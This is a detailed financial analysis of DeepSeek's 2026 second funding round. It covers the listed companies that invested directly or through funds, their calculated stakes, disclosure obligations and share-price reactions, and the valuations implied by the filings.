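Twelve listed companies appear to have invested directly in the second round. By calculation, they and their affiliates put in about 54.4 billion yuan, just over half the reported total. For six of the twelve, it is unclear how much of the stake belongs to the listed company itself. Press coverage of the round includes almost no statements from the companies about why they invested or on what terms.

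### The twelve companies

Twelve listed companies that invested directly reportedly have a combined market value of about 9.5 trillion yuan, but it is unclear who first published this figure, when, or which companies it covered. The table below is a reconstruction from the registry and may not match the original twelve. It leaves out the phone maker vivo and the social media company Xiaohongshu, which also invested directly but are not listed.

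The partners' names and percentages come from the registry, as 杨 set them out on 19 November. The sums are calculations. They assume that the round raised 105.5 billion yuan and that everyone paid the same price. The state AI fund invested outside the holding platform and accounts for about 1 billion yuan of the total, which leaves about 104.5 billion for the platform. Meituan's part, for example, is:

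104.5 billion × 2.8696% ≈ 3.0 billion yuan

| Listed company | Partner in the holding platform | Tie to the listed company | Share of the platform | Calculated sum (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent (internet) | Shanghai Hengxiu | Subsidiary | 9.5653% | 10.0 |
| CATL (batteries) | Three funds with "Shidai" in their names | Related funds, reported together with the chairman's money | 9.5653% | 10.0 |
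| China Mobile (telecoms) | China Mobile Investment Holdings | Subsidiary | 7.6522% | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities (broker) | CITIC Securities Investment | Subsidiary | 7.6522% | 8.0 |
| Meituan (food delivery) | Meituan Longzhu | Affiliated investment firm | 2.8696% | 3.0 |
| China Telecom (telecoms) | China Telecom | The listed company itself | 2.8696% | 3.0 |
| Midea (home appliances) | Midea Investment | Exact tie unclear | 2.8696% | 3.0 |
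| Luxshare (electronics manufacturing) | Lizhen Precision (Kunshan) | Part of the wider Luxshare group | 2.7739% | 2.9 |
| NetEase (games) | Hangzhou Leihuo Wanxiang | Subsidiary | 2.3913% | 2.5 |
| Trip.com (travel) | Shanghai Kehui | Control by contract | 1.4348% | 1.5 |
| GigaDevice (chip design) | GigaDevice | The listed company itself | 1.4348% | 1.5 |
| Geely (cars) | Zhejiang Geely Industrial Investment | Probably a company in the unlisted parent group | 0.9565% | 1.0 |

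The October press reports support most of these sums. According to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), which relays The Information's list, Meituan, Midea, Luxshare, Geely, Trip.com, vivo and Xiaohongshu each invested between 1 and 3 billion yuan. The calculated sums match both ends of that range, with Geely and Xiaohongshu at 1.0 billion and Meituan, Midea and vivo at 3.0 billion. They also match both ends of the 2 to 8 billion yuan range reported for each of the five large state-owned institutions, with CICC at 2.0 billion and China Mobile and CITIC Securities at 8.0 billion. The October reports give no second-round sums for NetEase and GigaDevice, so those two figures are based only on calculation.

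Before rounding, all twelve sums also fall within 5 million yuan of a multiple of 100 million. The reported total of 105.5 billion yuan is therefore probably close to the truth, which the registry's proportions alone cannot confirm. If that total were a tenth too high, Tencent would have paid about 9.09 billion yuan and Meituan 2.73 billion, which are odd amounts to agree on. A total half the size would still give fairly round sums, but no press report suggests one.

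CITIC Securities was by far the largest investor among the brokers. 上海证券报's *出资超95亿元！至少9家券商参投DeepSeek* (2026) counts at least nine brokers in the round and calculates that they invested a total of about 9.52 billion yuan. CITIC Securities' subsidiary invested 8 billion yuan, about 84% of that total. 东方财富网's *9家券商入局DeepSeek，中信证券成行业最大“赢家”* (2026) also ranks CITIC Securities first among the brokers.

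Together, the twelve companies and their affiliates hold 52.04% of the platform, which gives them about 9.0% of DeepSeek from this round. Their individual indirect stakes in DeepSeek range from about 0.17% for Geely to 1.65% each for Tencent and the CATL group.

Three of the twelve also invested in the first round, so their total stakes are larger. Tencent owns a third of Hangzhou Chengli, the first-round partnership, which now amounts to about 2.3% of DeepSeek and brings Tencent's total to roughly 4.0%. If the other first-round investors also received shares in proportion to the investments reported in the press, the CATL group has about 2.8% in total and NetEase about 1.1%.

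### What does the 9.5 trillion yuan measure?

The 9.5 trillion yuan is the stock market's valuation of everything the twelve companies own and do, including Tencent's games, CATL's battery factories and China Mobile's phone network. It shows how large DeepSeek's backers are. What they spent on DeepSeek is a tiny fraction of it:

10.0 + 10.0 + 8.0 + 8.0 + 3.0 + 3.0 + 3.0 + 2.9 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 54.4 billion yuan

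54.4 billion ÷ 9,500 billion ≈ 0.57%

If the twelve companies' shares fell by an average of 0.6% in a day, their combined market value would drop by more than they invested in the round. For most of them, then, the DeepSeek stake cost less than an ordinary day's change in market value.

The 9.5 trillion figure is also imprecise, even if the list of companies is right. Share prices change daily, and several of the twelve have shares trading in both mainland China and Hong Kong, often at different prices. In 2025, only about 4% of China Mobile's shares traded in Shanghai, and they cost considerably more than those in Hong Kong. Valuing the whole company at the Shanghai price would have added about half a trillion yuan to its market value, roughly nine times what all twelve invested in the round.

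### How direct were the investments?

Even a direct investor holds only a share of the platform, and according to 郑, that share carries no votes in DeepSeek. An investor quoted in 证券时报's *确认！多家A股公司参与DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资* (2026) said that many of the new industrial investors had invested less directly, through outside funds.

Six listed companies invested directly, either in their own names or through subsidiaries, and supplied 33.0 billion of the 54.4 billion yuan. Only China Telecom and GigaDevice invested in their own names, with 4.5 billion yuan between them. Tencent, China Mobile, CITIC Securities and NetEase invested the other 28.5 billion through subsidiaries.

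The other 21.4 billion is harder to assign. Trip.com has the clearest claim of the remaining six. It controls Shanghai Kehui through contracts, an arrangement that Chinese internet companies listed abroad often use where the law restricts foreign ownership. Other people legally own the shares, but the contracts give the listed company control and the economic benefit. Trip.com's shareholders therefore probably have an interest in the stake, but that interest depends on the contracts being enforceable.

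Meituan Longzhu is an investment firm affiliated with Meituan. If its vehicle in this round also took money from outside clients, part of the 3 billion yuan and of any profit belongs to those clients. 杨 places Lizhen Precision within the "Luxshare system", which could also include companies belonging to Luxshare's controlling shareholders rather than to the listed company. It is similarly unclear whether Midea Investment belongs to the listed group, because Midea's founding family also has businesses outside it.

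Geely is the weakest case. The partner in the platform is Zhejiang Geely Industrial Investment, which appears to belong to the private Geely group that also controls the listed carmaker, Geely Automobile. If the investing company is not part of Geely Automobile, the carmaker's shareholders have no claim on the stake.

Press reports can hide this difference. 财闻's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a report on The Information's list, attaches stock codes to many of the investors' names, including Geely Automobile's Hong Kong code. Someone who bought Geely Automobile shares because of that article may have bought shares in the wrong company.

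A looser definition would add two companies. CICC has a subsidiary in the platform and is linked to a second partner, and their combined share works out at 2.0 billion yuan. A fund linked to China Life's private equity business has 4.7826%, or 5.0 billion yuan. If Meituan counts because of an affiliated investment firm, these two arguably should too. That would bring the total to fourteen companies and 61.4 billion yuan, though some of the extra money may come from the funds' other clients.

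### CATL and its chairman

The largest uncertainty in the table is the size of CATL's investment. 金融界 reports that CATL and its chairman, Zeng Yuqun, together invested 10 billion yuan in the second round, and 财闻 also gives a single sum for the two. Neither says how much came from Zeng personally, so the listed company invested at most 10 billion. If Zeng invested half of that, the twelve companies' total would fall to 49.4 billion yuan, or 0.52% of the 9.5 trillion.

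The registry lists three funds that make up CATL's share of the platform: Xiamen Shidai Yiyuan (4.9198%), Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan (4.4410%) and Fujian Shidai Zeyuan (0.2045%). These stakes imply investments of about 5.1, 4.6 and 0.2 billion yuan. Together they come to 10.0 billion, and the group's share of the platform equals Tencent's to the fourth decimal place. DeepSeek probably gave the CATL group one allocation of 10 billion yuan, which the three funds divided. The registry's list of the platform's partners does not show whether Zeng's money went into one fund or all three.

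The split matters because the mainland's lower disclosure thresholds for related-party deals apply when a listed company invests jointly with its chairman. CATL's net assets were about 247 billion yuan at the end of 2024, so the 0.5% threshold for a deal with a related company was about 1.2 billion. Its net assets have probably grown since, but even at 400 billion the threshold would be 2 billion, a fifth of what the group invested. Unless Zeng supplied most of the money, CATL very probably had to disclose the joint investment in some form.

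The press coverage does not establish whether CATL published a separate notice naming DeepSeek. The closest evidence concerns the first round. On 18 July, 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reported that three mainland-listed companies had issued announcements about their DeepSeek stakes, and it named CATL among more than 20 others that held stakes. This suggests that CATL had not published such a notice by then, although the newspaper called its count incomplete.

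CATL could have met its obligations without such a notice. If it set up the funds with Zeng or one of his companies, it may have published a related-party notice then, covering its commitment to them before anyone had chosen DeepSeek as an investment. Zhihu's September filing was similar. CATL's 2026 annual report should be more informative, because mainland annual reports have a section on major joint investments with related parties.

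GigaDevice may face a similar question. According to 智东西, The Information named the memory-chip maker CXMT and its chairman, Zhu Yiming, as investors but gave no sum for either. Zhu also founded GigaDevice and was its chairman in 2025. Neither he nor CXMT is named among the platform's partners, but one partner is Hangzhou Shixi Zhaoyi No. 1, a fund that holds more than 3.3% of the platform, or about 3.5 billion yuan. The fund's manager, Shixi Capital, has ties to GigaDevice, and "Zhaoyi" is part of GigaDevice's Chinese name. Zhu or CXMT could plausibly have invested through this fund, though no registry record or press report confirms it.

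If Zhu did invest through that fund, GigaDevice was investing alongside its own chairman, and the consequences would be greater than for CATL because GigaDevice is a smaller company. Its 1.5 billion yuan investment was about 9% of its net assets at the end of 2024, just under the level at which an ordinary purchase needs an announcement but well above the 5% at which a related-party deal needs a shareholder vote. The true percentage is probably lower, because GigaDevice's net assets have grown since then.

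### What the companies said

财闻 asked Tencent about the investment but had received no reply when it published its article at 14:15 on 30 October. The Information's list came out the same day, so Tencent may have had only a few hours to respond. The lack of a reply by then is therefore weak evidence of whether Tencent was willing to discuss the investment.

刘 went through the investors one by one on 19 November but quoted no comment from any of them, and 郑's article of the same day has none either. Both articles were quick reports on a registry change, and 刘 and 郑 may not have looked for earlier statements. A company could have mentioned DeepSeek in a stock exchange notice, on a results call or in a reply to an investor without either article reporting it, so this coverage does not show that the twelve companies kept silent.

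The timing of company accounts also made an early statement less likely. Third-quarter reports cover the period to 30 September, before the first reports that the round was complete. Companies could still mention a later investment in them, but the first accounts to routinely include the second round will be those for the whole of 2026, which mainland-listed companies must publish by the end of April 2027. Even those accounts may show only a larger total for unlisted investments without naming DeepSeek, because companies often combine small minority stakes into a single line of the balance sheet.

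Results calls and investors' questions are more promising places to look. Tencent, Meituan, NetEase and Trip.com usually hold calls in November, when an analyst could have asked about DeepSeek. Shareholders can also ask CATL, Midea or Luxshare about a DeepSeek stake on the mainland exchanges' question-and-answer sites, and the companies could confirm or deny one in a sentence. A reply from Midea or Luxshare would be especially useful because it could establish whether the listed company owns the stake.

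Trip.com's investment works out at 1.5 billion yuan, the same as Zhihu's commitment to Monolith's fund. But Trip.com is many times larger, and its Hong Kong listing was only secondary in 2025, so it very probably did not need the detailed filing and shareholder vote that Zhihu did.

The companies may have told DeepSeek much more than they told their shareholders. A single unnamed investor told 证券时报 in October that DeepSeek required every prospective investor to explain in writing what data and business cooperation it could offer. 杨 also reports that DeepSeek wanted investors whose businesses could support its own. People familiar with the deal told 杨 that some of the internet platforms in the round would later work with DeepSeek.

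刘 describes what each group could contribute. The internet companies have social, content and shopping services that could run DeepSeek's models. The telecoms operators have cloud services and business customers, phone and appliance makers control the devices people use, and chip companies have close links to the supply of computing power. This is 刘's own analysis of their businesses, not a list of agreed contributions.

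For shareholders in the smaller direct investors, such promises could matter more than the stake. Trip.com's look-through stake is about 0.25% of DeepSeek, so a gain or loss on it could affect the company's business less than an agreement to supply travel data or build DeepSeek's models into its booking service. None of the press accounts reports what Trip.com or any of the other eleven offered, or whether DeepSeek turned the written offers into binding contracts.

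## Which listed companies hold stakes through funds, and how did their shares react?

More than 20 listed companies, including Zhihu, invested in the second round through funds run by outside managers. Most are much smaller than the direct investors, and many disclosed how much they had committed. Three mainland companies had already disclosed similar stakes from the first round in July, and their shares rose sharply.

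### The July notices

Korrun, a luggage and clothing maker, agreed on 29 May to invest 40 million yuan in a new Monolith fund called Tianjin Lisi Xingling, according to Anhui Korrun's *Progress Announcement on Investment by Wholly-Owned Subsidiary with Professional Investment Institutions* (2026). By-health, which makes vitamins and supplements, committed 130 million yuan to the same fund.

On 1 June, By-health told shareholders in *关于与专业投资机构共同投资的公告* (2026) that the fund would invest in a single project, but did not name it. It said competition for the deal was strong and the outcome uncertain, and it relied on mainland rules that let companies delay disclosure. The sum was too small to need board approval, but Shenzhen's rule on investing alongside professional firms still required a notice. Zhihu's shareholders, by contrast, did not know in September that a target existed.

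All three companies named DeepSeek on the evening of 16 July, two days after the first-round investors entered the company registry. The third was Andon Health, a medical device maker that had invested through a different fund, Tianjin Shixiang. The table combines Korrun's follow-up filing of 17 July, *关于股票交易异常波动的公告* (2026), with press reports on the other notices, mainly 第一财经's *DeepSeek真实估值浮出水面？* (2026).

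| Company | Sum invested | Look-through stake | Control and materiality | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korrun | 40 million yuan | 0.0114% | Purely financial, with no material effect on results | Could lose some or all of the cost; exit may take longer than planned |
| By-health | 130 million yuan | 0.04% | No related-party tie to DeepSeek | Losses limited to the sum invested (June notice) |
| Andon Health | 750 million yuan | About 0.21% | No part in running DeepSeek and no control | Long payback period; may be unable to sell in time |

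By-health's percentage is heavily rounded. The fund raised 2.9 billion yuan and put all of it into Hangzhou Chengli, the first-round partnership. According to 叶 (2026), in *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人*, the fund held 9.70% of Chengli, which then held 8.52% of DeepSeek. By-health's stake was therefore:

(130 million ÷ 2.9 billion) × 0.0970 × 0.0852 ≈ 0.037%

The second round diluted all first-round stakes by about 17%. Unless the companies have bought more, their calculated stakes in DeepSeek are now about 0.009% for Korrun, 0.031% for By-health and 0.17% for Andon.

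### What happened to the three share prices?

Andon Health's shares started rising before it disclosed its investment in DeepSeek. On 15 and 16 July they beat the market by a total of more than 20%, which obliged the company to publish its *Announcement on Abnormal Stock Trading Fluctuations* (2026). In it, Andon attributed the rise to market sentiment and "concept speculation", meaning bets on a fashionable theme, and warned that the price could fall, but it also disclosed that it had invested 750 million yuan in DeepSeek. The shares rose by the daily limit on 17 July and opened at the limit again on 20 July, before falling back by midday. Even after that pullback, 第一财经 put the rise since 14 July at nearly 50% in five trading days.

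DeepSeek can explain only part of this rise. Andon's shares can rise by at most 10% a day, so they could have gained no more than 21% in the two trading days after the notice. They must have gained roughly another fifth before the notice. Some traders may already have traced Andon's stake through the registry, and reports on 15 July that DeepSeek was preparing to list could have encouraged them. But on the same day Andon forecast a first-half profit of 2.8 to 3.4 billion yuan, mainly because its investments in innovative companies had risen in value. DeepSeek probably contributed little to that profit, since its first round closed only in June. Andon had also invested in Moonshot AI, another Chinese model developer.

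Korrun is a better test. It had disclosed its 40 million yuan commitment in June, so the main news on 16 July was the name of the company behind it. The next day its shares rose by their 20% limit while the wider market fell sharply, according to 证券时报's *这些上市公司参股DeepSeek* (2026). 叶 gives Korrun's market value before the jump as 4.07 billion yuan:

4.07 billion × 20% ≈ 0.81 billion yuan

0.81 billion ÷ 0.04 billion ≈ 20

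Korrun's market value therefore rose in one day by about 20 times the cost of its DeepSeek stake. For the stake alone to justify that rise, it would have had to be worth about 21 times its cost only weeks after Korrun joined the fund.

By-health's shares also closed higher on 17 July but did not reach their daily limit. On the morning of 20 July, both By-health and Korrun rose more than 5%, then lost part of the gain by midday. Mainland shares generally fell in July, with the CSI 500, an index of mid-sized companies, losing 17%, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

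### Speculation or scarce access?

There is a reasonable case for paying extra for shares in a listed company with a DeepSeek stake, because they offer indirect exposure to DeepSeek, whose own shares ordinary investors cannot buy. Even professionals struggled to get in. One investor who had taken part in the first-round talks told 第一财经 that DeepSeek invited only a few institutions and attached many restrictions. In the second round, some fund managers raised money from clients, failed to get a place and had to return it, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek融资中最低调的一笔钱，16.5亿元，来自一桌浙江实业家*.

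Korrun's shares offer very little exposure to DeepSeek, however. Before the jump, 100 yuan of Korrun shares included about 1 yuan of DeepSeek, valued at cost. The figure for By-health was about 0.8 yuan, yet its share price rose much less. If traders had been paying for access to DeepSeek, the two should have moved by similar amounts. Korrun's market value was only about a quarter of By-health's, and small companies' shares are easier to push up.

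A stake could also be valuable as a sign that the company will do business with DeepSeek or that its managers have unusually good contacts. Korrun ruled out the first explanation when it said the investment had no direct connection with its main business. The second is hard to test, but a 40 million yuan investment in someone else's fund is weak evidence of special access. Speculation is by far the most likely explanation for most of Korrun's rise. Andon's case is less clear because of its profit forecast. The argument for special access is strongest for Zhihu, whose commitment to Monolith's fund was larger than its own market value when its shares jumped in November.

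A stake in DeepSeek may also be less attractive than the rush to invest suggests. The investor who spoke to 第一财经 rated DeepSeek's technology among the best in the world but declined to invest because the company had disclosed too little about how it would make money and how investors would exit.

证券时报 traced tiny first-round interests to more than 20 other mainland-listed companies, including the broker Huatai Securities, the liquor maker Yanghe and several large banks. Despite these holdings, the companies' shares had fallen by an average of more than 11% in 2026 up to 17 July. That average is only a rough guide to how the stakes affected share prices, since it covers more than six months and a bank's share price would hardly respond to such a small holding.

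### Did the exchange intervene?

Andon and Korrun both had to publish notices of abnormal trading under the Shenzhen exchange's rules. Korrun, which crossed the threshold on 17 July, said it had found no undisclosed material news and that its controlling shareholder and associates had not traded its shares during the rise.

These notices are automatic and do not mean that the exchange suspected wrongdoing. No exchange inquiry letter about a DeepSeek stake from either round had become public by early December. The clearest public warnings came from the companies themselves, and traders kept buying the day after Andon's warning.

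### Securities firms in the second round

上海证券报 found nine securities firms in the second round. CITIC Securities and CICC invested through subsidiaries and supplied about nine-tenths of the estimated 9.52 billion yuan. The other seven invested through funds.

That total is slightly too high because the newspaper applied the firms' percentage stakes in the holding platform to the full 105.5 billion yuan instead of the 104.5 billion that went through the platform. Applied to the lower figure, the percentages give 9.43 billion yuan for the nine firms: 8.0 billion from CITIC Securities, 0.5 billion from CICC and 0.93 billion from the other seven together. The CICC figure is lower than the 2.0 billion yuan calculated for its two vehicles because 上海证券报 attributes only a very small share of the second vehicle to CICC. That vehicle is apparently a fund that belongs almost entirely to other investors.

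For CITIC Securities, the investment is large even by its own standards. The subsidiary that made it earned 1.975 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, so the DeepSeek stake cost about four times its half-year profit. The seven smaller investors put in an average of about 0.13 billion yuan each. 东方财富网 lists their routes:

- Guoyuan, Orient, Zheshang and Huafu invested through Hangzhou Shixi Zhaoyi No. 1, the Shixi Capital fund with ties to GigaDevice.
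- Caitong used the same Monolith fund as Zhihu.
- Shenwan Hongyuan used Jiaxing Juyuan Yaohui, whose name suggests a link to the chipmaker SMIC's investment arm.
- CSC Financial used Fujian Shidai Zeyuan, the smallest of the three funds in the CATL group.

CSC holds its stake through a fund, so at least a little of the 10 billion yuan attributed to CATL and its chairman belongs to other investors. The amount must be small, because that fund put in only about 0.2 billion yuan.

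It is less clear who invested in the Shixi fund. Even if all seven smaller firms had invested their combined 0.93 billion yuan through it, other partners would have supplied nearly three-quarters of its roughly 3.5 billion yuan. The four securities firms therefore leave open whether GigaDevice's founder or the memory-chip maker CXMT invested in it.

### The Zhejiang industrialists' fund

Hengdian Baihui is a 1.65 billion yuan fund managed by the investment arm of Hengdian, a conglomerate in Zhejiang province best known for its film studios. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek千亿元融资落地背后* (2026) found 12 listed companies among its investors, most of them from Zhejiang. Their commitments add up to 1.386 billion yuan, or 84% of the fund. Most of the rest came from Hengdian's unlisted parent company.

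Companies began announcing commitments to the fund in late September. They said it would invest in fast-growing technology businesses, and in October several said it had completed its registration. Other companies published notices about two larger funds in the round. 证券时报 reported that Perfect World, a games company, had committed 50 million yuan to Monolith's fund and 100 million yuan to Shixiang Shangshi, a fund of 3.65 billion yuan. Century Huatong, another games company, committed 650 million yuan to Shixiang Shangshi. Litong Electronics, which rents out computing power, announced on 22 October that it was putting 95 million yuan into Monolith's fund.

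The sums below come from company notices, as reported in the press, and the stakes are calculated before fees. The figures for Century Huatong and Perfect World assume that Shixiang Shangshi put all its money into DeepSeek at the same price as the other investors.

| Company | Fund | Commitment (million yuan) | Look-through stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century Huatong (games) | Shixiang Shangshi | 650 | 0.11% |
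| Transfar Zhilian (logistics, chemicals) | Hengdian Baihui | 330 | 0.049% |
| Xinan (silicones) | Hengdian Baihui | 220 | 0.033% |
| Youngor (clothing) | Hengdian Baihui | 220 | 0.033% |
| Hengdian DMEGC (magnets, solar) | Hengdian Baihui | 165 | 0.025% |
| Perfect World (games) | Monolith's fund and Shixiang Shangshi | 150 | 0.025% |
| Robam (kitchen appliances) | Hengdian Baihui | 110 | 0.016% |
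| Litong Electronics (computing rental) | Monolith's fund | 95 | 0.016% |
| Jasan (textiles) | Hengdian Baihui | 66 | 0.010% |

The other six listed companies in the Hengdian fund each committed between 11 and 55 million yuan, directly or through a subsidiary. The table is also incomplete for Monolith's fund, in which reporters counted 13 listed companies.

Robam's stake is a typical example. The company supplied 110 million of the fund's 1.65 billion yuan, or 6.67%. The fund holds 1.43% of the platform, and the platform holds 17.265% of DeepSeek:

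0.0667 × 0.0143 × 0.17265 ≈ 0.000165, or about 0.0165%

At the round's price, the fund's share of the platform cost about 1.5 billion yuan. That leaves the fund around 150 million for fees or other investments, so about 100 million of Robam's 110 million went into DeepSeek.

Four of the 12 listed companies belong to the Hengdian group and invested alongside their parent in a fund run by a sister company, so the lower thresholds for related-party deals would normally apply. Hengdian DMEGC's 165 million yuan investment, for instance, exceeded 0.5% of its net assets, which were far below 33 billion yuan in 2024.

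Three of the companies answered questions from 每日经济新闻 in November. Transfar Zhilian said it had invested in DeepSeek for financial and business reasons, and that its logistics and chemical operations could use Chinese AI models. Robam mentioned its AI cooking strategy and its reliance on a professional investor's expertise, while Youngor said it was exploring new fields. Only Transfar suggested what it might do for DeepSeek, and none of the three was quoted as mentioning an expected return or a contract.

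According to 钛媒体, DeepSeek set conditions in September that favoured listed industrial companies and required each limited partner of a fund to commit at least 100 million yuan. But nine of the Hengdian fund's 15 limited partners committed less, as did Litong in Monolith's fund. Either DeepSeek relaxed the minimum or 钛媒体 reported it incorrectly.

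## What price for DeepSeek do the disclosures imply?

The disclosures imply that the second round valued DeepSeek at about 605.5 billion yuan including the new money, or 500 billion without it. The 605.5 billion figure is 10 billion lower than the valuation most Chinese media give, and no published source explains the difference. The price of a DeepSeek share rose by about 42.5% between the first and second rounds.

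### From a stake to a valuation

If an investor pays 10 million yuan for 2% of a company, the whole company is worth 500 million at that price. This is a post-money valuation, because the investor owns 2% of a company that already includes the new cash. In general:

post-money valuation = money invested ÷ look-through stake it bought

Subtracting all the money raised in the round from the post-money valuation gives the pre-money valuation. The registry gives the stakes in DeepSeek to four decimal places, so the hard part is finding a reliable figure for what an investor paid for one of them.

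The contributions listed in the registry seem only to set each investor's share of the holding platform, although they look like payments. 钛媒体 reported on 19 November that Tencent's subsidiary had a registered contribution of 328.949 million yuan for its 9.57% of the platform. The press puts Tencent's actual investment at 10 billion yuan, about 30 times as much. Treating the platform's total registered contributions of 3.439 billion yuan as the amount invested would value DeepSeek at just 19.9 billion yuan.

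### What Zhihu's 1.5 billion yuan bought

Zhihu's September filing supplies a reliable sum, the 1.5 billion yuan it committed to Monolith's fund. Multiplying the registry's percentages for Zhihu's share of the fund, the fund's share of the platform and the platform's share of DeepSeek gives its look-through stake:

0.1995 × 0.07174 × 0.17265 ≈ 0.002471, or about 0.247%

1.5 billion ÷ 0.002471 ≈ 607 billion yuan

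The 607 billion yuan valuation assumes that Zhihu paid its full commitment, the fund put all its money into the platform, and no fees were deducted. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the true valuation is lower, because less money bought the same 0.247%. For example, if a 5% fee came out of the commitment, only 1.425 billion yuan would have reached DeepSeek, and the valuation would be about 577 billion. So 607 billion is the maximum, unless the fund borrowed money to invest.

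The true figure is probably close to that ceiling. 中金在线 found no other investment by the fund. Under the terms in Zhihu's filing, the fund returns unused contributions to the partners. The manager can also waive its fee, and Monolith's first-round fund left no money uninvested.

Two other funds show how far off the method can be when a fund keeps some money back. On 22 October Perfect World published the final sizes of Monolith's fund and Shixiang Shangshi, according to 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). The table's last two columns use a valuation of 605.5 billion yuan, which the next calculation derives from Tencent's investment.

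| Fund | Size (billion yuan) | Share of the platform | Valuation if the fund invested everything (billion yuan) | Cost of its stake at 605.5 billion (billion yuan) | Left over (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith's fund | 7.52 | 7.1740% | 607 | 7.50 | 0.02 |
| Shixiang Shangshi | 3.65 | 3.3479% | 631 | 3.50 | 0.15 |
| Hengdian Baihui | 1.65 | 1.4348% | 666 | 1.50 | 0.15 |

If every investor paid the same price, the lowest of the three ceilings applies to the whole round. An analyst with only the Hengdian notices would have overestimated DeepSeek's valuation by about 60 billion yuan.

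### Checking the result against Tencent and the state AI fund

Tencent invested through a subsidiary, so no outside manager's fees complicate the calculation. The weakness here is the sum itself, because the 10 billion yuan comes from press reports. It bought 9.5653% of the platform:

10 billion ÷ 0.095653 ≈ 104.5 billion yuan paid in through the platform

104.5 billion ÷ 0.17265 ≈ 605.5 billion yuan

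The result is within 0.3% of the one from Zhihu's filing. The difference matches the roughly 20 million yuan that Monolith's fund apparently left uninvested.

The agreement also supports the reported total of 105.5 billion yuan. If that total were a tenth too high, Monolith's fund would have paid only about 6.8 billion yuan for its stake and left 0.7 billion unused, which is hard to reconcile with the fund's terms. The total can hardly be much higher than reported either, because even if the fund spent all its money, the round raised no more than about 105.8 billion yuan.

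The state AI fund offers a separate test, because it bought its shares outside the platform. The platform's purchase left 32,237 yuan of the new registered capital for the state fund. At Tencent's price, each yuan of registered capital cost about 30,400 yuan:

32,237 × 30,400 ≈ 0.98 billion yuan

The state fund's 0.98 billion yuan is very close to the 1 billion that 智东西 reported, citing The Information, which suggests the fund paid the same price as the other investors even though it holds its shares directly. Adding the 0.98 billion to the 104.5 billion that went through the platform gives the reported total of 105.5 billion.

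### The value before the new money

Subtracting the money raised gives the pre-money valuation:

605.5 billion − 105.5 billion = 500 billion yuan

Multiplying the old registered capital of 16,447,496 yuan by the price of 30,400 yuan per yuan of capital also gives 500 billion yuan, to within about 0.01 billion. The parties very probably agreed on a valuation of exactly 500 billion and calculated the price from it.

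Press reports from before the registry change support this. On 13 October, 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek二轮融资增至1000亿元，投前估值约5000亿元* (2026) relayed a Caijing report that DeepSeek had doubled its fundraising target to about 100 billion yuan while keeping the pre-money valuation near 500 billion. According to 动察Beating, Bloomberg gave the same valuation when the round closed on 22 October.

DeepSeek therefore responded to strong demand by selling more shares at the same price. The new shares made up 17.4% of the company at 105.5 billion yuan, compared with about 9.1% if it had stopped at its earlier target of 50 billion.

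### Why do the media report 615.5 billion?

The 615.5 billion yuan figure appeared on 30 October in 金融界's account of The Information's investor list. 刘 and other reporters later repeated it as the post-money valuation. According to 金融界, the Securities Times attributed it to an informed source in the deal. None of these articles shows how the figure was calculated.

A post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan does not fit the other figures. At that valuation, an investment of 105.5 billion would buy 17.14% of DeepSeek, but the registry lists the new shares as 17.43%. Monolith's fund would also have had to pay about 7.62 billion for its stake, 0.1 billion more than the fund's entire capital.

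The higher figure may include shares that DeepSeek has promised but not yet registered, such as employee options. To explain the difference, these would have to be worth 10 billion yuan, or about 1.6% of the company. 动察Beating reports that DeepSeek set aside a 5% option pool in the first round, but a pool of that size would be worth at least 25 billion yuan at the second-round price, so it would match only if the higher figure includes just part of it.

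The difference could also come from a mistake in an early report that others copied, since Chinese media write the two valuations as 6055亿 and 6155亿, which differ by one digit. There is no direct evidence for this either. The research firm Sacra cites Crunchbase, a database of company funding, for a third valuation of $90 billion, or about 600 billion yuan. That is closer to the calculated result, but it may be heavily rounded, so it doesn't settle the question.

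The gap changes the value of Zhihu's stake by only about 25 million yuan, or less than 2%. The calculated 605.5 billion is the better figure for the shares now in the registry, because it agrees with Zhihu's filing and with the sums reported for individual investors.

### What did the first round cost?

The same method works for the three notices that mainland companies published in July, but their percentages are rounded. By-health's 0.04% could be anywhere from 0.035% to 0.045%. The table gives the range of valuations consistent with each rounded percentage, and a calculation for the Monolith fund that Korrun and By-health both joined.

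| Investor | Sum invested | Disclosed stake | Valuation from the disclosed stake (billion yuan) | Range allowed by rounding (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith's first-round fund | 2.9 billion yuan | 0.8265% | 350.9 | 350.9 |
| Korrun | 40 million yuan | 0.0114% | 350.9 | 349.3 to 352.4 |
| By-health | 130 million yuan | 0.04% | 325.0 | 288.9 to 371.4 |
| Andon Health | 750 million yuan | About 0.21% | 357.1 | 348.8 to 365.9 |

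第一财经 used Korrun's and By-health's notices to estimate a valuation of 325 to 350.9 billion yuan, and 证券时报 similarly gave 320 to 350 billion. The lower figures come entirely from By-health rounding its stake. Its unrounded stake of about 0.037% gives 350.9 billion, the same as Korrun's, because both companies invested through the same fund. Andon's range includes that figure, although fees in Andon's own fund could have raised its implied valuation slightly.

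The best estimate of the first-round post-money valuation is therefore 350.9 billion yuan. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) also puts it above 350 billion, based on Korrun's filing.

凤凰网科技 reports a higher valuation of nearly 400 billion yuan, and 动察Beating reaches a similar figure by adding the option pool and the new money to a pre-money valuation of 350 billion. But at 400 billion, the Monolith fund's 2.9 billion yuan would have bought 0.725% of DeepSeek, less than the 0.8265% in Korrun's notice. Counting a 5% option pool that DeepSeek had not yet issued would raise the valuation implied by that stake only to about 369 billion. The higher figures may come from mistaking a post-money valuation of 350 billion for a pre-money one.

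DeepSeek's pre-money valuation in the first round was about 320 billion yuan, or 300 billion if the 20 billion that Liang reportedly invested counts as new money along with the outside investment. DeepSeek's registered capital rose in July from 15 million to about 16.447 million yuan. At the first-round price, the new shares cost 30.9 billion yuan, which is close to the reported total from outside investors alone. Liang's direct holding also stayed at about 5.1 million yuan of registered capital, falling from 34% to 31% only because the total grew. Liang's money therefore probably went in earlier or bought no new shares.

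### The price rise and the dilution

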